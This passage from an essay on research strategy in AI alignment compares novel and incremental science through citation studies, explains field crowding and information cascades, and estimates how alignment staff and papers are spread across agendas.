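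The cases are more useful for comparing how soon the evidence arrived. Researchers could expand their work on RLHF in stages. A run on an Atari game took about a day and cost around $60, and each success justified a somewhat larger experiment, so nobody in 2017 had to decide whether to stake a whole organisation on the method.

SAEs could also have been given a small test earlier. About 17 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the report from Smith and colleagues, whose main comparison needed only a few thousand labelled requests. Some of that wait was unavoidable, because researchers first had to train SAEs on reasonably capable models, but Google DeepMind's team believes it would have progressed much faster if it had tried practical tasks earlier. An earlier test would have been a reason to move some people to other work, but not to abandon SAEs, which turned out to be good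 at finding things researchers hadn't expected.

MIRI had no comparable test, so until its new kind of AI could do something, the only evidence of progress was its leaders' sense of how fast they were moving. Those leaders went from reporting "steady progress" to giving up within a year. ARC was in a similar position until it chose to compete with random sampling. That target gives ARC and its funders a way to notice if heuristic arguments don't work, although it doesn't make them more likely to work.

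A funder that backed whatever showed measurable progress early would have chosen RLHF in 2017. It would also have favoured SAEs throughout 2024, when each new design reconstructed a network's activity a little more accurately than the last.

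## Whether novel research pays more than incremental research

Alignment research has tried too few new directions to show how often they succeed. Older sciences have produced tens of millions of papers, and several groups have used them to compare novel research with incremental research, which checks or extends existing results. Nearly all of these studies measure a paper's success by how many later papers cite it.

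### How researchers measure novelty

Most studies judge a paper's novelty from its list of references. A paper that cites both a chemistry journal and a psychiatry journal has probably drawn on both subjects. The combination is unusual if few other papers cite those two journals together.

To decide what counts as unusual, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, shuffled the citations between papers at random, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. They then compared how often two journals appeared together in real reference lists with how often they did so in the shuffled ones:

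z = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose papers from one year cite journals A and B together 40 times. In the shuffled versions, the pair appears 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Then z = (40 − 100) / 15 = −4, so the pair is much rarer than chance would predict. A score above zero means the pair is more common than chance would predict. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored about 22 when paired with *Experientia* and about −18 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

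The measure can miss a radical idea. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) compares two famous biology papers. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA cited the *Journal of Geophysical Research* alongside the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, a pair that scored −26.7. Baltimore's paper cited ordinary biology journals, including a pair that scored 51, but proposed that genetic information could pass from RNA to DNA as well as from DNA to RNA.

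Other researchers look at a paper's content, for example by checking whether it links two chemicals that no earlier paper had linked. A third measure, disruption, depends on what happens after publication. A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. The usual formula is:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but nothing in its reference list, b is the number that cite both the paper and something in its reference list, and c is the number that cite something in its reference list but not the paper itself. If a is 6, b is 2 and c is 2, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. Scores range from −1, when every counted paper cites the paper together with its predecessors, to 1.

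### Conventional papers with a small unusual part

Uzzi and colleagues scored 17.9 million papers. They asked whether a paper's typical pair of journals was more or less conventional than the typical pair in other papers, and whether at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% with the most citations after eight years. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

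| | Few or no unusual pairs | Some unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 5.82 | 9.11 |
| Less conventional overall | 2.05 | 5.33 |

The most successful papers were very conventional overall but had some unusual pairs. Only about 7% of papers were like this. Papers with unusual pairs and a less conventional base did slightly worse than papers that were conventional throughout. Uzzi and colleagues found much the same pattern in other decades and when they looked at 243 fields separately.

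One explanation is that other researchers find a new idea easier to understand and use when the rest of the work is familiar. Newton, for example, presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had helped him develop them. A more mundane explanation is that a paper in the middle of a busy field has more potential readers to cite it.

RLHF loosely resembles the most successful kind of paper in Uzzi's study, since it combined deep learning with the existing idea of training machines on human ratings. MIRI's attempt to build AI without gradient descent was unconventional in its basic approach. Two cases are weak evidence, but together with Uzzi's result they are a reason not to value research just for being far from current methods.

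### More hits, more failures and slower recognition

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) used a stricter test. It looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Of the 661,643 papers from 2001 that it studied, 89% had no new pair. It classed a paper as highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

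Even a paper in the top 1% for novelty can consist almost entirely of familiar combinations of cited journals. One such paper was about valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Nobody knew how the drug worked. The researchers connected it with findings about how cells control their genes, and discovered that it blocks a protein involved in that control. Their paper cited 42 journals, which makes 861 possible pairs, and only nine of the pairs were new. One new pair was *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*.

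After 15 years, a highly novel paper had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in its field than a comparable paper with no new pairs. The absolute difference is small. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary papers reach the top 1%, about 16 in 1,000 highly novel ones do. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth instead of the middle.

Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. They did this to exclude accidental combinations, but the rule also excludes new combinations that nobody followed up, which may make novel work look more successful than it is. The researchers ran checks on this choice.

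Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% when judged on less than three years of citations. They moved ahead in the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers took nine years to move ahead. Highly novel papers also had 95% higher odds of being among the papers that other fields cited most, but no clear advantage in their own field.

A funder who judged the 2001 papers after two years would therefore have concluded that novel research had no advantage over incremental research. Asking experts in the same field would not have helped much. An alignment funder who relies on early citations could make the same mistake. Recognition can be slow even when feedback is fast, as happened with RLHF.

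### When novelty is a bad bet for the author

A scientist choosing a project also has to consider the chance that it will produce nothing to publish. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to estimate whether novel work is worth that risk. They built a network from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals if they appeared in the same paper.

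From 1983 to 2008, 86% of the links in new papers repeated links scientists already knew. That share hardly changed, even though unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 for every known link. Many of the unexplored links were surely not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues thought scientists were still missing opportunities.

Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average. Papers with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and papers that introduced a new chemical received 12.90. For a new chemical to be as good a bet as a repeat, the expected citations must be equal:

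12.90 × chance of publishing a new-chemical project = 8.38 × chance of publishing a repeat project

To collect at least as many citations on average, new-chemical projects must be at least 65% as likely as repeat projects to lead to a paper. If 80 in 100 repeat projects lead to a paper, at least 52 in 100 new-chemical projects would have to do so. Foster and colleagues thought this unlikely, and concluded that repeating known links is usually the better way to collect citations. They could not check the success rates, because their data contain only projects that led to a paper.

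"Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies" suggests that scientists take risks that don't pay off on average because they hope for exceptional success. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists. But looking only at winners misses the people who took similar risks and won nothing.

Even if Foster and colleagues are right that the risk isn't worthwhile for the author, the field may be better off if more people take it. A young researcher whose three-year project fails may lose a career, while the field loses three years of one person's work and may learn what not to try. This supports paying people to attempt risky alignment work, so that they don't bear the whole loss if it fails. Whether the work is worthwhile for the field still depends on the same unknown failure rate.

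### How often and how far to change topic

Studies of careers seem at first to contradict one another. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers. Frequent switchers received fewer citations per paper at every stage of their careers. Those who switched often in their first 12 years also tended to publish less over their whole careers, but those who switched often later tended to publish more.

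*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found a likely reason for the lower citations of scientists who switch. Scientists who have already succeeded tend to stay where they are, so success may cause staying rather than result from it. Among physicists with similar past success, the link between switching and later citations almost disappeared.

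They then measured separately how often people moved and how far. A move from statistics to machine learning is short, while one from acoustics to lasers is long. The most successful group, which they called conservative adventurers, moved often but not far and made up about 14% of the 25,245 physicists in the study. Later papers by these physicists received up to 19% more citations each than those of people who moved rarely but far, and about 10% more than those of everyone else combined. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in chemistry and biomedicine, and it held after adjusting for team size, institution and popular topics. Physicists who shifted sharply toward this pattern also did better afterwards, though nobody can be sure why they changed.

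Most scientists may also prefer to move to nearby topics. In *Explore with caution*, Aleta, Meloni and colleagues (2019) followed about 181,000 physicists and found that those with careers longer than four or five years had usually changed topic almost completely, but within the same broad area of physics.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty", in which a paper has less impact the further its author has moved from earlier work. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving. The reviewer also suggested that the rewards might come later, which is plausible given how long the novel papers Wang studied took to be recognised.

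*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a PhD outside their previous field are less likely to get in than those who stay in their field. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. Those who switch fields and enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work, as measured by publications and citations.

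This is some evidence against Wentworth's hope that alignment can make faster progress by bringing in physicists. It is not strong evidence, because PhD applicants have much less training than the postdocs he has in mind, and alignment is so young that many of its researchers came from other fields. But it suggests that newcomers will need help from people who already know the field, which would be harder to give if the newcomers formed the mostly separate community he wants.

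The career data favour moving an alignment researcher to a nearby problem rather than a distant one, when there is a choice. Someone who has worked on sparse autoencoders could try decomposing a network's weights and would still use most of their skills. They would use fewer of them in agent foundations.

A team can also combine distant subjects without anyone changing field. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* points out that a biomedical team can draw on many areas even when each member is a narrow specialist. In Uzzi's data, about 50% of papers by three or more authors had some unusual pairs, compared with 36% of single-author papers. Resolution's plan to put game theorists and learning theorists in one organisation relies on the same idea.

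In Liu and colleagues' study of hot streaks, scientists tended to explore in small teams before a streak and work in larger ones once it began. The topic they settled on was usually not the most recent, the most popular or the most cited of those they had tried. This is weak evidence against choosing the direction with the best early reception, but the researchers identified the streaks afterwards, so a funder cannot use the result to decide which topic to choose in advance.

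### The value of incremental work

Citation studies probably undervalue incremental research. Wang and colleagues point out that many breakthroughs come from a long series of small steps after a novel idea. The original idea may get most of the credit in citation counts, and each small step may look unimportant.

Small improvements can add up to a large change. If each improvement to a safety method removes 10% of the remaining failures, then after twenty improvements only about 12% of the original failures are left (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), even though no single paper would look like a breakthrough. This assumes that researchers can keep finding improvements of the same size, which often becomes harder.

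RLHF needed both novel and incremental research. Novel experiments in 2017 used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, but without the incremental refinements that led to InstructGPT, it might have remained limited to tasks like that.

Checking other people's results can be very valuable even when it produces nothing new. Suppose 40 researchers are each about to spend a year on a technique that has a 50% chance of being useless. If two people can find out in a year whether it works, their two years of work save the others 20 on average. Smith's test of sparse autoencoders was useful in this way because it led Google DeepMind's team to move most of its effort elsewhere. A replication is most valuable when many people are about to rely on the result.

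Direct evidence on the value of replication and refinement is scarce, but citation data at least show that incremental papers are not a waste. In Foster's study, papers that only repeated known links received about two-thirds as many citations as those with new chemicals. Uzzi's conventional papers with few or no unusual pairs were hits slightly more often than the average paper. Neither result measures how much further work those papers made possible.

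### The dispute over disruption

Some people argue for more novel research because they believe science has become too cautious. Much of the evidence comes from a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Park, Leahey and Funk, who scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for disruption and found that the average score had fallen for decades. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total grew greatly.

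Critics think the decline may come from the data. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) points to papers that a database records as having no references. Such a paper automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, because it has no recorded references for later papers to cite. If databases are missing more references from old papers than from new ones, science will appear to become less disruptive even if nothing has changed.

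*Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) attributes most of the fall to growth in the number of papers and citations. The paper in the example above scored 0.4. If 12 more papers cite only its predecessors, its score drops to 4/22, or about 0.18, even though the number of papers that cite it but not its predecessors hasn't changed.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), the original team's reply, reports that the decline remains when they use the critics' own data and statistical model. It also says the decline is as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. That comparison would mean less if the index gives both kinds of paper similar scores.

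*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies, most of which report a decline. All three people who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on this one. Many of the studies use the same databases and similar formulas, so they may share the same errors. The more persuasive studies do not use citations. For example, an analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But a study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 found almost no trend after adjusting for other factors. Wu and colleagues respond that the study starts after the steepest part of the decline and leaves out some of the papers most likely to be disruptive.

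The share of disruptive work has probably fallen, but it doesn't follow that science needs more of it. Researchers in a mature field may have good reasons to build on what is already known. The general trend is also weak evidence about alignment, since many of the exceptions are in young or fast-changing fields. One of the studies Wu and colleagues list found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, although another found that AI patents became less disruptive.

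A third study on the list, which bears more directly on alignment, followed about 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved from universities to companies later produced work that was less novel, less disruptive and less cited. This fits Resolution's complaint that the AI companies make too few bets. But companies may keep some of their most useful results secret, and their researchers may be improving products in ways that citations don't measure.

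### From citations to safer AI

Citations measure attention, which can be a poor guide to usefulness. A study of citations would have counted the early papers on sparse autoencoders as successes, although the method later gave disappointing results in practical tests. Such a study would also miss much alignment research, because many researchers publish in blog posts and company reports that journal databases do not cover.

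Unpublished failures are a more serious problem because they can reverse a result. Suppose 100 novel projects produce 40 papers, 4 of them hits, while 100 incremental projects produce 80 papers, 6 of them hits. The novel papers have a higher hit rate, 10% against 7.5%, but a novel project is less likely to produce a hit, at 4% against 6%. Alignment funders could avoid this error by tracking every project they fund, including those that produce nothing. Conjecture did something like this when it published the disappointing results of Refine.

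The greater risk of novel work probably carries over to alignment better than the size of its reward does. People know less about an unfamiliar method, so its results should vary more in any field, but the reward depends on what counts as success. Biology has thousands of highly cited papers, while some alignment researchers are looking for a solution to a problem that nobody can work around. They can infer very little about their odds of finding that solution from a 57% increase in the odds of a highly cited paper.

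The studies also do not show what would happen if funders asked for more novelty. People who now write novel papers may do so because they have noticed a promising connection or are unusually able. If a funder pushed everyone else to do the same, many would have to choose connections they had rejected, and some would just add a few unusual references to the work they already planned.

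## Why research fields crowd into a few topics

Foster and colleagues found that biomedical papers mostly repeat known links between chemicals. They also estimated how strongly scientists preferred known links to unexplored ones, adjusting for how many of each were available. This preference grew sharply between 1983 and 2008.

A field can crowd into a few topics even if everyone in it is sensible and hard-working. Researchers copy choices that others seem to have made for good reasons. They also need regular results to keep their jobs, and some questions are much cheaper to study than others.

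### Following other people's choices

People often judge a topic by who else works on it. This is reasonable, since the others may know something, but it can lead a whole field to the wrong topic through what economists call an information cascade.

Suppose one of two topics, A and B, is better, but nobody knows which. Newcomers arrive one at a time. Each forms a private impression that has a 70% chance of being right, and can see what earlier arrivals chose but not why. Ann and then Ben arrive, both with impressions that favour A, and both choose it. Chloe's impression favours B, but she can work out that Ann and Ben both leaned toward A, which makes two impressions against one, so she chooses A as well. Everyone after Chloe is in the same position and chooses A whatever they privately think. Even after a hundred people have joined A, only Ann's and Ben's choices are evidence that it is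 the better topic.

Ann and Ben have a 9% chance of both being wrong, in which case everyone follows them to the worse topic. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The crowd eventually ends up on the worse topic about 16% of the time (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49)). If the hundred had compared impressions before choosing, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

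A cascade is also fragile, because a single good public test can outweigh the two impressions it rests on. Researchers rushed into sparse autoencoders after one prominent paper, and Google DeepMind pulled back after a practical test, which looks a little like this pattern. But many of those researchers had their own reasons for liking the method, and nobody has shown how much they copied one another.

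### Careers that reward steady results

Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, point out that scientists need to publish steadily to win promotions and grants, and often do so by adding to work they have already begun. They compared the first eight and last eight papers of 14,715 physicists across 67 broad topics. Most had changed their interests little, and larger changes were rarer.

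Zeng and colleagues found that physicists also switch topics least when they are young and most around the twentieth year of their careers. By then many scientists have secure jobs and can risk a failure, but they also have more students and collaborators who bring them new topics.

Advisers pass the lesson on to students. In *Risky Business*, Musser (2026) describes how a prospective adviser gave Brandon Ogbunu a ten-year plan when he was choosing a graduate school in 2003: pick a family of viruses, work on it, move to a related family and then apply for a grant to start a lab.

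Funders could try to protect people whose risky projects fail, but they often can't tell bad luck from idleness. Research on Research's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* describes an economic model of this problem. Suppose that 10 of a funder's 100 researchers do no work. If the other 90 choose safe projects that succeed 90% of the time, 19 people fail, and more than half of them are idle. If the 90 choose risky projects that succeed 20% of the time, 82 people fail, and 10 of them are idle. A funder who cuts off everyone who fails would drop 9 people who worked hard in the first case and 72 in the second, so researchers who expect this will choose safe projects.

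Scarce funding makes researchers even more cautious. Jon Lorsch, director of an institute at the US National Institutes of Health, told Nautilus that most scientists don't want to be conservative, but constant worry about losing funding discourages them from starting risky work. Alignment has a similar problem if Braun and Shlegeris are right that its job market rewards less ambitious research.

### Cheap questions and neglected genes

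Humans have more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and approved drugs target fewer than 10% of them. Scientists widely accept that better targets may lie among the little-studied genes, but they still concentrate on a small subset. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, give cost as one reason. Genes that laboratory mice also have are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to explore them earlier. But whether mice share a gene is a poor guide to whether it causes a particular human disease.

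A topic's early advantage can last for decades, because each study leaves data and methods that make the next one easier. The newsletter writer Rinesi quotes research on drug development that found companies repeatedly return to proteins that earlier drugs targeted and to proteins that interact with them. One practical reason is that clinical trials are very expensive.

AI researchers share models, code and benchmarks, so they could easily crowd into a few topics in the same way. If a ready-made benchmark cuts a year's project to three months, researchers can produce four times as many results on that topic for the same effort, even if it is no more important than other topics.

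### When one good option stops the search

Hoelzemann and colleagues describe another cause of crowding, which would remain even if every question required the same resources and everyone was perfectly rational. In one version of their model, five people choose among five projects, see everyone's results, and then choose again. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. People who choose the same project all receive its full value.

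If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people spread out and try every project. Each earns 3.6 on average in the first round. In the second, they all move to the best project they have found, which is worth about 11 on average. Each therefore earns about 14.6 in total.

Now suppose everyone learns beforehand that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Someone who tries an unknown project while the others stay put can expect only 11.4, so nobody tries one, and they all earn 12 instead of 14.6. Exploring would help the whole group, but the person who explores bears all of the expected loss.

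The researchers tested this on 180 people, mostly students, who searched for gems online in groups of five. Each of five mountains hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, in rising order of value, and a diamond was behind one mountain in five on average. In some rounds the researchers revealed a ruby at the start. The share of hidden mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points compared with rounds with no gem revealed. When there was a diamond to find, they were 56% less likely to find it. Their earnings fell by only about 5%, because a ruby is still a decent prize. Revealing a topaz made no clear difference, and revealing a diamond helped.

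Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain could profit from it, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, though groups still explored less. When only one person could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared.

Something similar seems to happen in medicine. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. The link drew attention away from other genes, and scientists did not find the real cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, turned up only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had received a similar number of papers.

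Hoelzemann and colleagues studied thousands of diseases and found that those where researchers had a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. A moderate early find delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. The pattern held when they used only the differences that came from which genes mice happen to share with humans, which makes it less likely that diseases with moderate early finds were just harder. A weakness is that their score for a gene's promise depends partly on how many sources support it, so it may reflect how much attention the gene has had.

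The experiment resembles alignment in some ways: RLHF works fairly well on current models, many results are public, and everyone would benefit from something better. Unlike Wentworth's explanation of crowding, this one doesn't require anyone to avoid hard problems or leave the field. But the players knew how common diamonds were, while nobody knows whether alignment has a comparable discovery to find. In the model, the whole group does best by staying with the good option if great discoveries are rare enough.

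### What reviewers recognise

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that reviewers and readers in a crowded field have too much to read, so they judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones. Authors learn to tie their work to those papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. When many new ideas arrive at once, they also compete for attention, so none of them builds up an audience.

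If this is right, larger fields should replace their leading papers more slowly. Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. They scored the similarity of the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The typical score was 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000.

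Citations also became more concentrated as fields grew. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Papers that reached the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in small fields, but less than a year in the largest ones. This suggests that a paper in the largest fields has little chance of gaining readers gradually.

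In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans give another explanation that they can't rule out. A young field may try several directions, settle on a fruitful one, and then grow because it chose well. A stable list of famous papers also doesn't prove that everyone studies the same question, since people with very different aims may cite the same standard method.

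Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in their data. Alignment is far smaller, so its researchers can probably keep up with most of the work that matters to them. But those who submit to machine-learning conferences depend on reviewers from a very crowded field.

Grant panels may be no better at recognising unfamiliar work. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), the statistician John Ioannidis calls it "almost a joke" that the National Institutes of Health asks reviewers to score proposals for innovation. He thinks very little truly innovative research can get approval from a panel of 30 established scientists.

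### Does crowding slow discovery?

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tried to measure how much crowding reduces the efficiency of research. The science writer Philip Ball explains their method in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. The researchers used papers from 1976 to 2010 to build a network of molecules, linking two molecules if scientists had studied them together. They described scientists' strategy for choosing experiments with five numbers, one of which was how strongly scientists prefer molecules that already have many links. They considered a strategy efficient if it needed few experiments to find a given share of the links now known.

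UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the researchers then tried thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer. Real scientists concentrated more and more on well-studied molecules as their field grew older. The efficient strategies instead moved toward riskier experiments on more distant molecules over time. Discovery would also have been faster if scientists had published their failures, because others would not have repeated them.

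This is good evidence that scientists could have filled in the network faster, but not that medicine would have advanced faster. Ball notes that working out how a known drug acts may be very useful without adding a link to the network. In *Is Science Getting Less Risky?*, Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, adds that scientists may have chosen conservative experiments for good scientific reasons rather than because of bad incentives.

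### AI tools and narrower science

AI may make crowding worse, because it is most useful where data are plentiful. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that had used AI, and a panel of experts checked a sample of its choices. The version that *Nature* accepted includes data up to 2025.

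Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, the researchers mapped each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured the width of the region that a batch of papers filled. The region was 4.63% narrower for papers that used AI than for other papers, and it was narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The main reason seemed to be that scientists used AI where data were abundant. How much funders favoured a topic made almost no difference.

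AI may not explain all of the gains for individual scientists, because productive scientists may be quicker to take up new tools. Hao and colleagues still found a gap when they compared people with similar early careers, but they don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. The narrowing is real but small, and AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so they can't have narrowed whole sciences by much. Some of the narrowing may also come from wording, since two papers that both describe a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours.

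Most of the AI in the study was also older and more specialised than today's language models, which can suggest questions as well as analyse data. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes the overall effect on creativity as uncertain, because AI may make searches near existing knowledge easier and distant searches less likely.

Hao and colleagues left out computer science, so their result doesn't show whether AI research is narrowing. The study of about 143,000 AI researchers mentioned earlier is more relevant, since it found that those who moved to companies later produced work that was less novel. A company that supplies a field's models, computers and jobs could narrow it unintentionally, because questions that suit those models become the easiest to study.

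### When crowding is right

Sometimes a topic is crowded because it is the best one. Rzhetsky himself thinks that concentrating on a small area works in new fields, where many experiments are likely to find something, but becomes wasteful as a field matures. Alignment is young, so this could justify concentration for now, though only on topics where experiments teach people something.

Some results also need the work of many researchers. A new method may take years of refinement before anyone can use it, as RLHF did, and Ioannidis thinks that combining findings and making incremental progress can matter more than disruptive innovation.

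Several teams working on one question can also catch one another's mistakes. Suppose a team testing a useless safety method has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. The chance that three independent teams all make that mistake is 0.8%. But if all three use the same flawed dataset, the chance could still be close to 20%. Checking results is therefore a good reason for more people to join a topic if they bring different data or methods.

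### Telling useful concentration from waste

The number of researchers working on a topic doesn't show whether that many should be. One way to find out is to ask researchers to rate several topics privately, before they see what others think. If their ratings differ widely but nearly all of them work on the same topic, they are probably following one another or responding to incentives.

It would also help to compare what the latest arrivals to a topic have found with what the first ones found. If the last ten people to join have learned almost nothing new, the next person should probably work on something else. This test can mislead when a topic needs a long period of dull work before it produces anything.

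Hao and colleagues looked at pairs of papers that cited the same earlier work. The closest pairs that did not cite each other were 77% closer in subject than the closest pairs that did. Teams that deliberately check one another's work usually cite it, so this gap suggests that some scientists were unknowingly doing nearly the same research. Part of the gap may be chance, since there were about ten times as many pairs that did not cite each other.

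The best evidence would come from an experiment. A funder could find researchers willing to work on either a crowded topic or a neglected one, assign them by lottery, and compare the results some years later. In alignment, the funder would have to compare results using proxy tasks, and some topics may be crowded because they have the best proxies.

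## How alignment effort is spread today

Without such an experiment, anyone asking whether alignment is crowded has to work from counts of people, papers and grants. Individuals and small teams have compiled several of these counts from public information, but even their estimates of how many people work in the field differ.

### How many people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, counting two half-time people as one. The same writer's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical figure covers 67 active organisations. The writer estimated the size of each one by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and recent research, then making "an intuitive guess".

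The writer estimates that the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year, but this is probably too low. The estimate is based on the assumption that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, so it includes growth from new organisations but not from the expansion of old ones. The total may also be too low. One reader noticed that each new version raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current number could be 50 to 100% higher, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

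Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, its name for adjusting models by optimising their output. That figure and the growth analysis's estimate can both be right, because they cover different people. Arb Research included the teams that turn newly trained models into products at most AI companies, whereas the growth analysis tried to count only teams that work on safety full time. Whether those product teams are doing alignment research is partly a matter of definition, and counting them could nearly double the size of the field.

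Arb Research's website also has estimates for smaller agendas, including *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which Google DeepMind's team adopted, and *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025).

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Papers and posts listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 | 18 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Neglected approaches | 15 | 3 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 | 4 |

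These are rough guesses, and for weak-to-strong generalisation the top of the range is ten times the bottom. They also overlap. David Baek, for example, is listed under both weak-to-strong generalisation and pragmatic interpretability. Some of the people listed probably don't do this research full-time, such as Dario Amodei, who is listed under pragmatic interpretability but runs a company.

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio pointed out that the entry on neglected approaches linked correctly to the company's work but gave it made-up titles, probably written by a language model. The website now lists real papers.

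### What researchers publish

Arb Research's review is more useful as a map of topics. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and lists about 770 papers and posts, some more than once, under 74 agendas.

| Kind of work | Agendas | Papers and posts | Largest agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and controlling current models | 25 | 222 | Control (22), removing particular knowledge from a model (18) |
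| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | Sparse coding, which includes SAEs (44), reverse-engineering (33) |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | Attacking models to see how they fail (57), capability tests (34) |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Agent foundations, a theory of concepts, and predicting how future AI will behave (10 each) |
| Several AIs, or many people's values | 6 | 62 | Alternatives to aligning a single agent (13) |
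| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | AIs supervising other AIs (8), debate (6) |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | AI that resembles the brain (6), AI with formal guarantees (5) |

The first three rows account for nearly four-fifths of the output, and theory for about 8%. But output is a poor guide to effort. Iterative alignment has by far the most staff in the first table but fewer than half as many papers as sparse coding, presumably because product teams have less reason to publish. Arb Research also says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that already fits into a paper, so it would probably miss a theorist two years into a confused but promising idea.

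The division looks different when Arb Research sorts agendas by the problem they address. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the problem that an AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. These counts don't show how many people work on either problem, since one agenda may have 500 people and another two, but critics of the field could still reasonably point to the gap.

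Figures for the largest companies are older. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It found none mainly about control and none about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. The total number of papers differs between versions of the report. A summary quoted in Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* gives 80, while the institute's own page gives 61.

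A broader count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. About 12% of them (1,178) were on safety and reliability, but "reliability" includes much work that most alignment researchers would not call alignment.

Companies' lists of publications are hard to compare. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* drew on 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index began only in 2023. A language model classified each one from its title. Anthropic's research page lists 50 posts under alignment and 35 under interpretability, but a post can be a short note or the result of a year's work by twenty people.

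### Where newcomers are going

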